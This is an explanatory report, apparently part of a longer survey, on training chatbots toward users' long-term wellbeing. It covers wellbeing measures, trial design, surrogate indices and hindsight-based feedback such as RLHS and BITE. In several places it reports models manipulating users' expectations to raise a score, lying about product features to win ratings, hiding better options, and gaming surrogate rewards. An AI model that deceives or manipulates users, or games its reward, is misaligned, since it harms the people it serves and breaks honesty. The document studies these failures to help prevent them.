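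Simply rewarding effects further in the future is not enough either. A longer horizon can reveal that clickbait pleases people now but loses their trust later. It also gives a system time to influence users in slower ways and be rewarded for it. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases and over a long enough period, the first target always favors influencing the user if the changed user gives higher average rewards than the unchanged user ever could. Hindsight feedback has a similar weakness, because the system may have already changed the user who is looking back.

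### Raising the score by lowering expectations

A wellbeing score is open to the same kind of influence. As a rough model, suppose people report their satisfaction by comparing their lives with their expectations:

reported satisfaction = how life is − how the person expects it to be

If people report wellbeing as how good their life is minus how good they expect it to be, someone whose life is a 6 and who expects an 8 reports −2. The score rises to zero if their life improves to an 8 or if their expectations fall to a 6. A chatbot can't find the user a kinder partner or a better job, and its conversations may change the user's expectations more easily than their circumstances.

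Ibrahim and colleagues' trial is slight evidence that this could happen, since an agreeable chatbot left people less satisfied with their social lives, perhaps by raising their expectations. A model trained to raise that satisfaction score could do so by persuading users to expect little from their friends.

An AI system could also change what people are willing to report about their wellbeing. Bernheim gives the extreme example of someone who says they are extremely happy because a gunman has ordered them to. In a milder example, a policy cuts everybody's income by 5% but also encourages a social norm against complaining, so reported happiness may rise although people are worse off. A chatbot that praised users for staying positive could similarly raise reported happiness without making anyone happier.

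Lowering a user's expectations raises their preference-satisfaction score, whether or not it is good for them. Somebody with an incurable illness may live better after giving up hope of a cure, and a good counselor might help with that. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's point that people also adapt their preferences to what is available to them, which can include oppressive conditions.

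How easily this can happen depends on how the developer defines wellbeing. If wellbeing means contentment, Alice has gained, at least until she falls ill. If it means getting what she wants, she is also doing well, because most of her current desires are satisfied. A measure that included her health would show a loss. Objective measures like this are harder to inflate, because conversation alone can't easily improve blood pressure or an exam result, but they depend most on the developer's opinion of what makes a life good.

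### Aiming at good assistance

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose training an AI system to meet the standards of its role, rather than to satisfy preferences or raise a wellbeing score. For a general assistant, the target would be the ideal of a good assistant. They reject preferences as a target because preferences change, conflict from one setting to another and are sometimes incomplete, as when a person can't say which of two careers is better. They add that people construct their preferences from deeper reasons and values, which a single number doesn't capture.

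Such an assistant would admit uncertainty about what the user wants. If the user faced a hard choice between careers, it would help them understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It would put the user's considered values ahead of a passing request that conflicts with them, and let those values change without manipulating them. It would also respect other people, and might refuse to help the user harm them.

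This is less of a break with current practice than it sounds. Annotators who compare answers for helpfulness and truthfulness already judge them against a standard, and mostly don't report what they would want for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat those judgments as evidence about the standard. An annotator can recognize that a comforting lie in the letters case is bad assistance without knowing whether it would make the man happier.

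People who disagree about the good life may also find it easier to agree that an assistant shouldn't lie or manipulate. But somebody has to set the standards, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in the system to negotiate them. Judging an assistant by such standards also gives up a direct check on results. An assistant could meet every standard of honesty and respect and still leave its users lonelier, and nobody would find out without tracking how those users fared.

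### Consent and its limits

Anderson and colleagues reply to the charge of paternalism by making wellbeing an optional target. Users could opt into a mode that aims at their long-term wellbeing and leave it at any time. When the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why, citing the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it.

If users consent to a system that aims at their wellbeing, much of the objection that it is paternalistic goes away. Someone who asks for a demanding coach and gets one has no more reason to complain of paternalism than someone who hires a personal trainer. Letting users choose a mode also makes disagreement about what is good for people matter less, because those who reject one mode's idea of wellbeing can use another. But Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels steer people too. A button marked "wellbeing" makes the alternative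 sound unhealthy. Sunstein and Thaler argue that such steering is unavoidable, since a cafeteria, for example, has to put some food at the front of the counter.

The right to overrule the assistant conflicts with what some users want from it. Alice asked hers to refuse future requests, and an assistant that always gives way can't do that. It could remind her of her earlier request, ask whether she has changed her mind, and order the food if she insists. That keeps her in charge but protects her less when she is most tempted. An assistant that held firm would keep its promise to her, but only by overriding what she wants now.

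The models in Williams and colleagues' study gave reasons even for their harmful answers, so an explanation protects people only if they can check it. Consent also means little if the system has already changed what the user would consent to, as with Alice, who by the end would happily agree to everything her assistant had done.

An optional wellbeing mode may also fail to reach the people who would gain most from it, since many users choose a sycophantic model when they can. This limits how much good the mode could do, but it is not a reason to withhold it.

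### People other than the user

Suppose a user wants help persuading a frail parent to change a will in the user's favor. The user would rate a persuasive letter highly, and the money might leave them better off for years. Helping could therefore score well on immediate ratings, informed preferences and user wellbeing, even though it would harm the parent and the other heirs.

Replacing preferences with wellbeing could be worse for other people. A wellbeing target covers only the user, whereas people's preferences often include their families, strangers and moral principles. When students in Benjamin and colleagues' study departed from the option they expected to make them happiest, they sometimes cited their families' interests. An assistant that served only a student's wellbeing would have counted those interests only as far as they affected the student. Anderson and colleagues cite evidence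 that people who pay attention to others tend to have higher wellbeing, so a user's wellbeing and other people's interests conflict less often than one might think. But that evidence is a correlation, and it doesn't protect the family when a selfish choice would make the user better off.

One response is to add other people's welfare to the target. In its simplest form this means maximizing

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

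where each U is one person's welfare and each w is the weight that person gets. The economist John Harsanyi showed that, under standard assumptions about rationality, a decision-maker who respects unanimous preferences must maximize a sum of this form. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that those assumptions are doubtful for real people and that comparing one person's gain with another's loss needs an ethical justification the formula can't supply. An assistant would also know very little about the parent, who isn't in the conversation.

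Another response is to set limits that the user's benefit can't outweigh. Anderson and colleagues favor limits on harm to others, on damage to shared facts and on unequal treatment of different groups of users. Some of these harms are invisible in any single conversation. If an assistant tells each side of a quarrel that it is right, both may leave satisfied, and only someone who saw both conversations would know that the assistant had made a settlement less likely.

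Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would also give more say to the people a system affects. If most users would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, adding up their preferences favors building it, but the stories' writers might deserve a veto. To judge harm, developers could recruit raters from the groups most exposed to it, who often know more about its effects. Like other raters who aren't the user, they can object to an answer that the user would welcome.

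## Can long-run effects on users be measured well enough to train on?

Training on wellbeing requires a numerical measure of it, even if philosophers leave open what wellbeing consists in. Governments already collect such data. According to the OECD's (2025) guidelines on measuring subjective wellbeing, close to 90% of its members, which are mostly wealthy countries, asked about life satisfaction in national surveys by 2023. The guidelines cover how people judge their lives, how they feel from moment to moment (affect), and whether they find their activities meaningful and feel competent and autonomous (eudaimonia). A developer has a harder task than a statistics office because it must isolate a chatbot's effect on its users, which is small compared with the effect of everything else that happens to them.

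### The instruments

| Instrument | What it captures | How often it is practical | How it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-satisfaction scale | A person's judgment of their life as a whole, usually from 0 to 10 | Every few months | Moves slowly, and shifts with the wording and setting of the survey |
| PERMA-Profiler | Positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment | Every month or so | Asks about life in general, so recent changes may barely register |
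| Experience sampling | Feelings at the moment a phone prompts for them | Several times a day, for a week or two | Interrupts people, who may skip prompts when busy or upset |
| Day reconstruction method | Feelings during each episode of the previous day | One day at a time, with long gaps | Relies on memory, and one day may be unusual |
| Regret questions | Whether a person wishes they had acted differently | Once the consequences are known | Miss harm that the person never discovers |
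| Goal-progress questions | Movement towards an aim the person has named | Weekly | Ignore whether the aim was worth having |
| Behavioral records | What people did, such as sleep, exam results or app use | Continuously | Leave out how people felt and why they acted |

The wording and setting of a survey can change reported wellbeing more than a chatbot does. According to the OECD, people report higher wellbeing by phone than in person, and several studies found lower scores on the web. Its guidelines also advise against asking about wellbeing right after questions that stir strong emotions, as a survey in the chat window would do after a conversation about a divorce.

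The PERMA-Profiler is a questionnaire based on the psychologist Martin Seligman's account of flourishing. Butler and Kern's *The PERMA-Profiler* (2016) describes how studies with 7,188 people reduced hundreds of candidate questions to 15, three for each part of Seligman's account, plus eight on matters such as loneliness and health. One part is "engagement", which here means absorption in an activity. A sample question printed by EdTech Books is how often people lose track of time while doing something they enjoy, so someone who talks to a chatbot until three in the morning could score higher on it.

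Experience sampling avoids most errors of memory, but it depends on people answering prompts on their phones. *Participant Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment in Movement Behavior Research*, a review of studies of adolescents and young adults, found that participants answered 91% of prompts in studies with one prompt a day and 77% in studies with several. The true rates are probably lower, because 13 of the 48 studies dropped some participants from their analyses. *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden* reports an experiment in which people who received more prompts found the study considerably more burdensome (by 0.83 standard deviations) but did not answer a significantly smaller share of them.

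In the day reconstruction method, which Kahneman and four colleagues introduced in 2004, participants divide the previous day into episodes and rate how they felt in each. This keeps the recall period to about a day, the longest the OECD recommends for measuring feelings as people experienced them.

Questions about regret and goal progress relate more closely to the purpose of a particular answer. But some students in Benjamin and colleagues' survey expected to regret choices they did not consider mistakes. Measures of goal progress can also mislead. A user who sensibly gives up on a failing business makes no progress towards saving it, and a chatbot that praises every small step may raise reported progress without any real change.

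Records can correct mistaken self-reports. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) tracked some participants' phones and found that other apps took up about three-quarters of the time freed by quitting Facebook and all of the time freed by quitting Instagram. The 2020 Facebook trial had relied on self-reports, which suggested that participants spent more of the freed time offline. But phone records don't show whether the new activity was better for them.

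### Comparing one person's 7 with another's

When people rate their lives, one person's 7 may mean the same as another's 5. Random assignment deals with this as long as people's scoring habits stay the same, because both groups will contain about as many generous scorers as harsh ones. It fails if the chatbot changes what people expect of their lives, and so how they score them.

Adaptation is hard to interpret for the same reason. Suppose someone reports a 7 before a promotion, an 8 just after it and a 7 a year later. They may have stopped enjoying the new job, or they may enjoy it just as much but now expect more from an 8. The timing of the survey also matters, because a developer would see a gain from the career advice after a week but none after a year.

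Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, raised a more basic objection. Answers put people in order, but they don't establish how far apart the steps on the scale are. Suppose every user of version A of a chatbot reports a 6, while half the users of version B report a 3 and half report a 10:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | All 6 | Half 3, half 10 |
| Average if all steps are equal | 6 | 6.5 |
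| Average if a 3 is really worth 2, a 6 worth 6 and a 10 worth 8 | 6 | 5 |

Both ways of scoring keep the answers in the same order, but a different version comes out better under each. Bond and Lang show that well-known results can be reversed in this way. For example, a US program helped poor families move to better neighborhoods, and whether it made them happier depends on whether happiness follows a bell curve or a curve with a long upper tail.

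Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, examined how much this damages the field. *A Happy Probability* (2024) replies that the steps need not be exactly equal, only close enough that treating them as equal makes no practical difference. The OECD recommends numbered scales from 0 to 10 partly because they encourage people to treat the steps as equal.

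The reply is convincing for large differences but less so for chatbots, because even a mild change in spacing can outweigh a tiny average effect when some users gain and others lose. A developer can guard against this by also checking how many users fall to very low scores. In a university news release by Paul (2019), Bond calls a single summary score "really seductive" but favors measures that take many things into account. Reinforcement learning would still require combining those measures into a single score.

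### Can the moments be added up?

A developer could avoid overall judgments by sampling people's reports of their feelings and adding them up, as in Kahneman and colleagues' theory of total utility. The total is only as good as the reports. A patient who rates pain during a colonoscopy may also feel fear, hope or curiosity, which a pain scale doesn't capture.

Adding up episodes also assumes that each one contributes the same amount to any life it could be part of, which is true of very few episodes. A conversation with a chatbot about a quarrel can make the next morning tense or friendly, and the user may look forward to the conversation beforehand and think about it for days. Researchers can extend the episode to include these effects, but then they must also include whatever the tense morning led to, and so on until the episode is a whole life, the only one that doesn't depend on any other.

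This is a serious objection to giving each conversation its own wellbeing score. It is a weaker objection to comparing two randomly assigned groups over a month, because researchers who sample users' feelings throughout the month don't have to decide where any episode ends. A conversation's later effects count towards the total if they occur within the month.

### How many people a trial needs

The number of people needed in each of two equal groups is approximately

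n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size if it exists. For d = 0.05, the formula gives about 6,300 people per group. An effect of that size is realistic for a digital product, since it lies between the effects of giving up Instagram and giving up Facebook in the 2025 trial. By comparison, Allcott and colleagues cite an average of 0.27 for psychological interventions.

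Asking participants the same questions before the trial makes its estimates more precise. If people's earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier answers removes about half of the variance in the later ones, so about 3,200 people per group are enough.

The effect of a single answer is far smaller. Suppose a user reads 300 answers in a month, and each contributes equally to a total wellbeing gain of 0.05 standard deviations. One answer then contributes about 0.00017 standard deviations. Detecting an effect 300 times smaller requires 300², or 90,000, times as many people, which is about 565 million per group.

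A trial can also miss serious harm to a few people. If a model lowers the wellbeing of 2% of its users by half a standard deviation and doesn't affect anyone else, the average falls by only 0.01 standard deviations, and detecting that takes about 157,000 people per group. If the developer could identify the vulnerable users beforehand and test only them, about 63 per group would be enough.

### People who don't answer

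These figures refer to people who complete the final survey, and such people are hard to find. For the Facebook part of the 2025 trial, Meta invited 10.6 million users. About 673,000 clicked on the invitation, 19,857 made up the main sample, and 17,802 completed the final survey.

A low response rate limits how far the results apply to other users, but random assignment still makes the groups comparable. Dropout after assignment is worse because it can make the groups differ. In the 2025 trial, people paid to stay off the platform for six weeks were about two percentage points more likely to finish than the control group. Allcott and colleagues judged this unlikely to affect their results much.

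A gap of that size could still matter in a chatbot trial. Suppose 90% of one group and 88% of the other reply, and the extra repliers in the first group have wellbeing a full standard deviation below everyone else's. Even if the chatbots had identical effects, the groups would appear to differ by about 0.02 standard deviations, almost half of the effect the trial was designed to find.

Surveys inside an app are especially prone to this error, since someone who left because the chatbot made things worse won't see the question. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, describes a similar problem with short tests on such platforms. These tests include too many highly active users and may miss infrequent users altogether. A wellbeing trial would therefore have to contact people outside the chatbot,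 including those who have stopped using it.

### Finding the cause

Even a complete set of answers doesn't establish what caused a change. Denton and colleagues note that many other personal and social influences affect people who use AI, which makes outcomes hard to trace to a model's behavior. Statistical adjustment is a poor replacement for random assignment. When Allcott and colleagues applied standard non-experimental methods to their own data, the estimates differed from the experimental results in unpredictable directions.

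Randomly assigning users to models can show that one model was better for its users than another, but not which answers made the difference. In reinforcement learning, working out which ones did is called credit assignment. Suppose a user discusses an unhappy job with a chatbot in forty conversations and is much happier in a new job three months later. The improvement may have come from a question the chatbot asked in the second conversation, which led to all the later conversations. Rewarding every answer equally would also reward bad advice that the user ignored.

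Such errors average out with enough users, but the number needed can be very large. In the earlier example, 300 answers had a combined effect of 0.05. If that effect comes from a single trait, such as ending with a question, and researchers give the trait to all of a person's answers or to none, they need about 12,600 people in total. If they instead toss a coin for every answer, they need 300 times as many, or about 3.8 million, because nearly everyone receives close to 150 answers of each kind and users' experiences hardly differ.

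The calculation assumes that the effects of individual answers add up. Sometimes, though, a trait matters only through repetition, as when weeks of agreement change what a user expects from friends. Randomizing the trait separately for each answer could then miss the effect entirely, because no user would experience the trait consistently.

### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

Developers don't always have to wait for the long-run outcome. Medical researchers often use a surrogate, an early measure that stands in for a later one, such as tumor size for survival. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several early measures into one prediction of the long-run outcome.

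The method uses two sets of data. The older set contains early measures S, background characteristics X and the late outcome Y. Researchers use it to calculate the surrogate index:

index(S, X) = average Y among people with those values of S and X

In a new randomized trial, they know S and X but not yet Y. They calculate the index for each participant and estimate the late effect as

average index in the treated group − average index in the control group

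For example, a developer might know from users of an older model how loneliness and goal progress after one week relate to life satisfaction after six months. It could then test a new model for a week and predict the six-month effect.

The estimate is correct under three assumptions. Assignment in the new trial must be random, or as good as random once researchers adjust for X. The early measures must predict the late outcome in the same way in both datasets, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. Finally, the treatment must affect the late outcome only through the early measures, an assumption called surrogacy. Under surrogacy, two people with the same S and X have the same expected outcome whichever treatment they received.

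The method worked well when Athey and colleagues tested it on a job-training program in California. The first six quarters of data gave a good estimate of the effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from waiting the full nine years. But *Estimating long-term treatment effects* tested the method on nine long trials in development economics and found that it underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average. An error of that size is tolerable for a large anti-poverty program, but it could be as large as a chatbot's entire effect on its users.

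### When the surrogate rises and the outcome falls

A surrogate can even predict the wrong direction. In a simple linear case,

late effect = direct effect + b × (effect on the early measure)

where b is the effect of the early measure on the late outcome. Suppose that feeling supported after a week improves later wellbeing, with b = 0.3, and that a new chatbot raises this feeling by 0.2. The index predicts a gain of 0.06. If the chatbot also leads people to neglect their friends, and this has a direct effect of −0.10, the true result is a loss of 0.04. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) stresses that even a strong correlation between surrogate and outcome does not rule it out.

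When Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results less relevant, people worked harder at rewriting their queries, but they gradually lost confidence in the site and came back less often. A developer who took activity within a session as an early sign of satisfaction would have approved the change. Chatbot users may likewise send more messages when the answers are bad.

The paradox can also arise without a direct effect, if something unmeasured influences both the early measure and the outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that an index may then overestimate late effects. For instance, people with supportive families may make quick progress on their goals and also be happier six months later. Older data would then make the progress itself look more beneficial than it is. *The Proximal Surrogate Index*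 (2026) develops a method for handling such hidden influences, but the method requires its own assumptions.

Reversals are uncommon in ordinary product tests. Most participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe did not consider them a widespread problem, and thought that publications overstate them because they make interesting stories. In 200 tests at Netflix, launch decisions based on two weeks of data would have matched those based on two months 95% of the time. But these companies were predicting business outcomes, not wellbeing. Reversals were also more likely when content quality changed, and fine-tuning a chatbot on ratings changes the content of every answer.

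### Why fine-tuning strains the method

In an ordinary product test, a designer chooses a change and uses the index to predict its long-run effect. If the index becomes a reward, training searches for answers that raise it, including answers that raise the early measures without improving the outcome. Athey and colleagues give a simple version of this problem. Clicks on informative advertisements may predict purchases, but a clickbait advertisement can attract clicks from people with no interest in the product. Also measuring time spent on the seller's website would reduce the error, but a trained model could learn to raise that too.

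The same failure occurs when people do the optimizing. At the workshop, one participant described finding that engagement after 7 days predicted engagement after 60. A team could then send everyone a notification every seventh day, which would raise 7-day engagement but stop it from predicting 60-day engagement.

Surrogacy also requires the early measures to capture everything the treatment does. A permanent change to a chatbot keeps affecting users after the first week, so measures taken that week will miss some of its effects. A developer would have to assume that the later weeks resemble the first, which is doubtful for effects such as dependence that take time to develop.

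Learning the index from past trials instead of ordinary user data would avoid some hidden influences, but it requires at least as many long trials as there are early measures in the index. Sigerson and colleagues report that few companies have enough, and that an index learned from one kind of change can be misleading for another. For a chatbot, each substantially different model may require new trials. An index can also be right on average but wrong for some people. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) cites work that puts bounds on the share of people whose surrogate could improve while their actual outcome gets worse.

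### Privacy, and comparisons between versions

To train on the later effects of individual answers, a company would have to keep conversations for months and link them to users' moods, illnesses, marriages or jobs. These records would be most useful for conversations about such personal matters, where ratings are least reliable, but those records are also the most sensitive. A leak could expose what a user confided and what happened afterwards. Users who knew about the link might also speak less openly to the chatbot or answer surveys less honestly.

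Asking for consent is essential, but many people will refuse or provide too little data. In the 2025 trial, participants could earn extra money by letting the researchers track their phones, yet only 29% of the Facebook sample and 25% of the Instagram sample provided usable records. Training only on the people who agree would fit the model to an unusual group.

Comparing whole versions of a model requires much less personal information. The company needs to know which version each participant used and how they answered the surveys, but it doesn't need to link those answers to the text of their conversations.

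Such a trial is possible now. A developer could train two versions that differ in one respect, such as the weight on thumbs-up ratings, and randomly assign volunteers to one of them for several months. It would have to leave both versions unchanged during that time, or the trial would measure the effect of a series of updates. It could survey the volunteers about life satisfaction, mood and time spent with other people before the trial, after a month and after six months. At the response rates of the 2025 Facebook study, 12,600 completed surveys would require about 7.5 million invitations. A chatbot trial should need fewer, because participants wouldn't have to give up a product.

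The developer could use the result to choose between the versions and to test whether a faster measure would have favored the same one. Sigerson and colleagues recommend running long experiments, even if only a few, to check faster measures in this way. A company might manage a dozen such comparisons a year, which is too few to train on directly because reward models learn from tens of thousands of judgments or more. But a dozen is enough for the company to block the release of a version that leaves its users measurably worse off.

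## What training signals have been proposed in place of the immediate rating?

Developers could use a dozen long trials a year to stop a harmful release, but fine-tuning needs a score for each of many thousands of conversations. Researchers have therefore looked for signals that are available quickly and are more informative about a user's later life than a thumbs-up. Some proposals delay the rater's judgment or use a prediction of the outcome. Others score each answer against a standard, regardless of the outcome. Researchers have tested few of these proposals in experiments with people.

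### Rating with simulated hindsight

The most thoroughly tested proposal is to show raters the consequences of an answer before they judge it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In ordinary RLHF, raters have to guess how following a piece of advice would turn out, and the advice itself influences their guess. A chatbot can therefore earn a high rating by making the user too hopeful. In RLHS, a second model (the world model) simulates what the user does next and what results, and the rater sees this simulation before judging the answer.

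Liang and colleagues tested the idea mainly in an imaginary online shop. A customer needs a product with one particular feature and wants to pay as little as possible. The shop has three products to choose from. The chatbot can see all their features but the customer can't, so the customer has to ask. The result gets a utility score:

- A customer who buys nothing scores 0.
- A customer who buys a product without the required feature scores −1.
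- A customer who buys a product with the feature scores the lowest price of any such product, divided by the price paid.

If a customer needs 8K resolution and two televisions have it, one at $1,438 and one at $1,860, the customer scores 1 for buying the cheaper one and 0.77 (1,438/1,860) for buying the other.

Two formulas express the difference between judging before and after the outcome:

foresight value = Σ b(s | z) · EU(s, z)

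hindsight value = Σ P(s | w) · EU(s, z)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as which televisions have 8K, and the sum covers all such states. The customer's state of mind after the conversation is z, and EU(s, z) is the utility they can expect in state s, given what they will do next. The weights b are the customer's beliefs, which the chatbot has influenced. The weights P come from the world model's information w, which the developer can keep separate from the conversation.

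Suppose none of the televisions has 8K. If the chatbot says so, the customer buys nothing and the answer scores 0. If it claims that the cheapest set has 8K and leaves the customer 95% convinced, the customer buys it, and the foresight value is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1), or 0.90. An immediate rating therefore scores the lie higher than the honest answer. A world model with the correct product data gives the purchase a hindsight value of −1. Even a poor world model that assigns a 30% chance of 8K values the purchase at 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4, so the honest answer still scores higher.

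The chatbot can't raise that 30% by lying more persuasively, so Liang and colleagues argue that the world model needn't be accurate. Its accuracy still matters, though, because if it put the chance of 8K at 60%, the purchase would have a value of 0.2 and training would favor the lie again.

### What hindsight changed

Liang and colleagues fine-tuned two small Meta models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B played the customers, the raters and the world model. For each task they collected 11,000 comparisons, in which a simulated customer dealt with the chatbots of two stores and picked the better service. Raters with "partial hindsight" also learned whether the product they had bought met their requirement. The results for Llama-2-7B were:

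| Training method | When the rater judged | Average satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Before the outcome | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Reinforcement learning | Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning | After the simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while utility fell. Since no purchase scores below −1, an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something without the feature they needed. With hindsight ratings, utility rose during training and ended at 0.12 when the small chatbot served as its own world model. Liang and colleagues found the same contrast when chatbots recommended restaurants and online courses.

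They then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people in the United States. Each person made one imaginary purchase using a chatbot's prewritten replies and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return what they had bought.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
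| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned products | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost the same immediate ratings. People's immediate ratings correlated with their utility when they used the hindsight-trained chatbot, but not significantly when they used the other one. Immediate ratings may therefore be quite informative as long as the model isn't misleading the raters.

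### Where simulated hindsight could fail

In this study, simulated raters supplied all the training data, and people tested the finished chatbots. To check the simulated raters, Liang and colleagues gave ten of the training scenarios to 30 people each. In all ten, the majority preferred the same store as the simulated rater, and the simulated customers' purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten majority votes are weak evidence, though, and a model that can predict which store people prefer may be much worse at predicting how they will feel after a separation.

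Success was also unusually easy to define, because a television either has 8K or it doesn't. If a user asks whether to leave a marriage, the world model has to generate the following year, and there is no price list for judging how good that year was. A language model trained on many hopeful stories about new beginnings might predict a better outcome than leaving usually brings. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect, and that users can value the same outcome differently.

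Even in the simulated shop, a chatbot trained with partial hindsight could still deceive customers. In one example, two dishwashers had the adjustable racks a customer needed, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it, found that it had the racks, and had no reason to complain. Raters who see only the outcome of their own choice can't penalize a chatbot for hiding a better option. Liang and colleagues also tried "oracle hindsight", which shows raters how the alternatives would have turned out, but nobody can see that outside a simulation.

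The simulation must also run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight feedback approaches the judgment of a rater who sees the entire future. If utility in each period varies by at most 1, and each period counts γ times as much as the one before, then stopping after N periods can distort a comparison between two models by at most

γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ)

For γ = 0.9, the limit is about 3.1 out of a possible 10 after 10 periods, but only 0.05 after 50. For γ = 0.99, it is still about 60 out of a possible 100 after 50 periods. A short simulation is therefore enough for a purchase, but not for advice whose effects in ten years matter nearly as much as its effects tomorrow.

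### Asking the user again

A developer can avoid simulated outcomes by waiting for real ones. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built BITE, a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation twice. A language model sorts each conversation by topic. If the topic often leads to action, such as travel, shopping or job applications, the user gets a short questionnaire. The extension then checks for an email, such as a booking confirmation, that is on the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation. When one arrives, the extension shows the user the original exchange and asks for a new rating. It also asks permission to share the user's browsing history from the time in between.

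Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, 71 of which received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. About 69% of the recorded conversations were about homework. Trust changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them. Ratings of accuracy fell in 20 cases and rose in three. One participant passed on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy to colleagues, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed. Another raised their ratings for relevance and accuracy after reading several papers on the subject.

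Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested five qualities, and the fall in trust was the only statistically significant change (p = 0.045). If the tests were independent, the probability of getting at least one such result by chance would be about one in five. The repeated surveys may also have made people more critical, as one participant said they had drawn attention to the chatbot's habit of agreeing. The study is better evidence that delayed ratings can be collected than that they are usually lower.

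BITE collects data but doesn't train a model. A developer could use the second, delayed rating as the training label in place of the first, or train a reward model to predict it. Collecting enough data is feasible. Each participant supplied about nine pairs of ratings in two weeks, so around 3,400 people could supply 30,000 pairs. Large surveys of life satisfaction cost far more because they are designed to detect a small change in a person's whole life, whereas a delayed rating concerns one answer the user can still remember.

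However, an email is a poor sign that the consequences of a decision have occurred. A booking confirmation comes before the holiday, and many decisions never produce an email. Later ratings, like immediate ones, are a form of approval, so they can't correct a false belief the user still holds.

### Comparing whole conversations

Anderson and colleagues want to base the training signal on the whole course of a user's conversations instead of the next answer. The most direct way is to compare complete conversations by how they ended. A rater, or the user some weeks later, would prefer a conversation that led to less regret or greater clarity over one that left the user wishing they had seen the problem sooner.

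This requires only one change to existing methods. The reward model scores each answer, and the difference between the two conversations' total scores goes into the Bradley–Terry formula.

If a certain kind of answer appears more often in conversations that end well, its score will tend to rise over many comparisons, so nobody has to identify which answer led to the good outcome.

Trajectory comparison is fair only if both conversations start from the same situation. Suppose two people ask whether to quit their jobs, and the one with savings is happier three months later. The reward model may then learn to favor whatever the chatbot said to that person. A developer could randomly assign similar users to different versions of the model, but this would require many users. Simulating two continuations of one conversation would avoid that, but the outcomes would again be invented. Anderson and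 colleagues propose trajectory comparison without testing it, and call it the most expensive of their options because somebody has to collect the outcomes over time.

### Predicting the outcome along the way

One option that takes fewer resources is a value model, which predicts from an unfinished conversation how things will eventually turn out for the user. Developers would train it on past conversations with known outcomes. Its predictions could then give the model being fine-tuned feedback after every answer, instead of a single reward weeks later.

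Anderson and colleagues suggest adding the predictions through potential-based shaping, a technique from 1999. The shaped reward for an answer is

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where r is the original reward, Φ(s) is the prediction before the answer and Φ(s′) the prediction after it. The factor γ again sets how much later rewards count. Take γ = 1 and a conversation of three answers after which the user does well, for a final reward of 1:

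| Answer | Prediction before | Prediction after | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Third | 0.4 | 0 (conversation over) | 1 | 0.6 |

The model gets an immediate signal that its second answer probably made things worse. The shaped rewards add up to 0.5, the final reward minus the first prediction, because the predictions in between cancel. Shaping also lowers the total of every other conversation with the same starting point by 0.5, so the order of the totals and the behavior that earns the most reward stay the same.

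Because of this cancellation, a bad value model can slow training, but no value model can change what the model should ideally learn or correct a wrong objective. If the final reward is a thumbs-up, the ideal model is still the one that collects the most thumbs-ups, even if Φ predicts wellbeing perfectly. Anderson and colleagues write that shaping helps with credit assignment but not with specifying the goal.

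A developer who didn't want to wait for the real outcome might use the value model's last prediction as the reward instead. That prediction would no longer cancel out, so the language model would learn to produce conversations for which the value model predicts good outcomes, with all the risks of training on a surrogate.

### Markers of a good answer

The easiest signals to obtain in Anderson and colleagues' proposal are behavioral markers that psychologists associate with wellbeing. A judge can recognize them in a single answer, so training doesn't require information about outcomes. For example, an answer may help the user live with uncertainty instead of resolving it too soon, invite them to consider another person's perspective, or offer sympathy without endorsing their account of events.

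An AI judge could score these markers with a rubric. For the partner who is slow to reply, "probably just busy" would score poorly because it settles an open question without evidence. A better answer might acknowledge that waiting is hard, say that the silence could mean several things, and ask whether the user has raised it with the partner. That answer could score well the first time the user asks, before anyone knows that the question will come up every night.

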